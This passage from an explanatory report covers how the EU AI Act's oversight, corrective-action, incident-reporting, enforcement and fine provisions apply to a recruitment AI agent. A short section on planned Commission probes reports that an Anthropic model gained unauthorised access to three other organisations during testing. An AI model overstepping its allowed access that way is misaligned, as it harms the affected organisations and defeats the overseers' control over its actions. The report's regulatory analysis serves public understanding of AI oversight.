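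For application 1187, the agent might still write "nothing found" next to the forklift licence. But the list of files would show a document called "forklfit certificate", and the officer could open it before deciding. She would also form her own view first, instead of checking a verdict the agent had already reached.

The redesign takes more of the officer's time. Without scores, she can't tell in advance which applications will end in rejection, so she has to read all 3,000. If a prepared file cuts her reading time per application from five minutes to three, the work takes 150 hours a month, close to a full-time job. The earlier combination of limits, selected approvals and samples took 74 hours.

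If the employer gave her 33 hours instead, she would have 40 seconds per file, enough to read "nothing found" and click "reject". The agent would again decide most cases, although every log entry would list her as the decision-maker. Assume the files would mislead a hurried reader about the same 54 people a month. If she noticed three quarters of the mistakes with enough time but only a tenth without it, wrongful rejections would rise from about 14 to about 49 a month.

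More time would not help if she saw only the agent's summary, because the misspelt certificate would not be in it, so ordinary software should list the files. She also needs the authority to invite someone the hiring manager would rather reject. Somebody still has to oversee the agent by comparing a sample of its files with the original applications, because an officer who decides every case may never notice what the files regularly leave out.

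An agent redesigned to only gather documents might qualify for the Act's exception for preparatory tasks. If it writes notes evaluating a job applicant, that is profiling, and the agent remains high-risk. The provider should make the change itself, because an employer that rebuilds the agent may take on the provider's duties.

Agents already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly. This can discourage providers from fixing poor oversight, because redesigning an old agent to improve oversight may end its exemption.

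### Corrective action and suspension

The provider's duty and the employer's duty have different triggers. Under Article 20, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, a provider must act immediately once it has reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act, even if nobody has been harmed. If overseers at eight customers fall below the catch rate the provider set in advance, the provider probably has such a reason, even if no applicant has complained.

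The provider must then bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". A better display is enough if it solves the problem. The provider must also inform its customers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

Under Article 26(5), an employer that deploys an AI system must suspend its use if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, without undue delay. The Act takes its definition of such a risk from the EU's general market surveillance law, which refers to harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable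 for the product's purpose. A growing penalty for career gaps that the officer can't detect in time probably meets that definition, though a single overlooked certificate probably doesn't.

The duty to suspend use covers risks that arise when the agent is used "as instructed", so it may not literally apply when the employer ignores the instructions. Suppose the instructions call for 74 hours of oversight a month and the employer provides 20. Even if the employer has no duty to suspend, it is breaching its duties to follow the instructions and support its overseer until it provides the full 74 hours or stops using the agent.

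The Act requires the deployer to suspend "the use of that system" and doesn't mention partial suspension. An employer that wants to suspend the system only for warehouse applications should ask the authority whether that is enough. It also needs a plan for reviewing applications by hand. About 143 arrive each working day, and at five minutes each, reviewing them would take one and a half full-time recruiters.

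### Reporting a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as death and serious damage to health, property or the environment. It is probably not a serious incident when a search tool overlooks certificates at random, but it could well be one when an agent rejects women because they took parental leave, since EU law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring.

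Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident to the authority in the country where it occurred as soon as it establishes that the agent caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest deadline runs from the day when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, broadly one that harms people across several member states | 2 days |
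| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that sells the same agent in several countries could have two days to report discrimination that took months to develop. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must follow the reporting rules itself.

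The provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deleting the agent's notes on career gaps to see whether the problem disappears, for example, would destroy the best evidence of how the penalty arose. The provider should stop the agent, copy the notes, record the model version and notify the authority before it experiments.

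The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 applied to Article 73, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not apply to recruitment until December 2027. The provider of the recruitment agent therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73 yet.

### Which authority enforces the rules

The recruitment agent runs on another company's model, so national market surveillance authorities would supervise it. They can demand its documentation, training and testing data, logs and, in some cases, source code. If an authority evaluates a risky system and finds a breach, it must give the provider at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Few providers could redesign and retest an agent that quickly, so many would have to disable it until they had finished. If the provider does not do enough, the authority must restrict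 or ban the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it.

Under Article 82, an authority can demand measures against a system that complies with the Act if it still endangers people. An agent that passes a test under Article 14 may therefore still have to be changed or taken out of use.

Rejected applicants can start this process, since anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to the authority. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affects them, unless other EU law already provides that right. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the agent if the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred.

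If the model's supplier sold its own recruitment agent, the European Commission's AI Office would supervise that agent instead. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and make a company's promises legally binding. If a company is late in complying with a decision, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

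So two recruitment agents that do the same job can have different supervisors. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division of responsibility and may delay intervention. They also doubt that governments can easily supply the technical expertise and money needed to supervise agents. The Act partly helps with access to information. If a national authority can't get what it needs about a model, the AI Office must, within 30 days, supply the information it considers relevant.

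### Fines, including for poor AI literacy

Article 99 sets fines for breaching the provider's duties under Article 16 and the deployer's duties under Article 26. It does not list Article 14 by name, but the Article 16 duties include making the system comply with Article 14 and taking corrective action. The maximum fine for either is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A small software company with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000, and a large employer with a turnover of €2 billion at most €60 million.

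Authorities must consider how many people were harmed, what the company did to reduce the harm, and whether it reported its own infringement. An employer that finds a fault through its own test and suspends the agent would be in a much better position than one that waits for complaints.

The duty to support AI literacy under Article 4 is not on Article 99's list. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the penalties for most companies, including employers that rent an agent, depend on national law. But Article 75c lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises up to the same €15 million or 3% for breaches that Article 99 does not list. A developer that sells an agent built on its own model could therefore face that maximum for neglecting its staff's AI literacy. An employer that assigns an untrained person to oversee a high-risk agent also breaches Article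 26(2), for which it can be fined up to that maximum in every member state.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

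The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used.

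Both incidents began in test environments, and the Act exempts research, so legal experts disagree about whether it applies to them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's powers here come from the rules on general-purpose models, which allow fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

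None of this concerns Article 14, which sets the human oversight requirement. No authority has yet ruled on whether an AI agent meets that requirement, and none can find a breach until the requirement takes effect in December 2027. The cases could still affect an employer indirectly, because the Commission can ask a supplier to restrict or withdraw a model. Any recruitment agent running on that model would then stop working.

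### Whether strict enforcement defeats the purpose of an agent

Companies buy agents so that people don't have to do the work. If authorities require a person to decide every rejection, the employer loses much of what it paid for. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Supporting innovation is also one of the Act's stated aims.

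In the example, the redesigned agent still does much of the clerical work, but it needs about 76 more hours of human work a month than the version with limits and samples, or about a minute and a half per applicant. Other uses would lose more from such a redesign. For example, an agent that has to act within seconds can't wait for a person.

The reply is that legislators accepted this drawback for a limited list of uses. Most coding and customer-service agents fall outside the high-risk class, so their users keep the full benefit of autonomy. Recruitment is on the list because a wrong decision can deprive someone of a job, and that person has no say in how much oversight the employer pays for. Article 82 supports this reply because it lets authorities act against a dangerous system even when its provider has followed every rule.

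The list is limited, but it includes hiring, credit, education and public benefits. Strict enforcement would burden employers, and it might also leave some applicants worse off if employers went back to recruiters working without AI, because recruiters discriminate too. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who decided without AI favoured women and Germans.

That is a good argument against suspending every imperfect agent, but a weaker one against strict enforcement, because the Act lets companies choose the mildest remedy that works. An employer that can show with test results that its officer catches most wrong rejections in time has a strong case for keeping the agent autonomous. Without that evidence, it can't show that applicants are better off with the agent than with a recruiter, so it has little basis for asking them to bear the risk.
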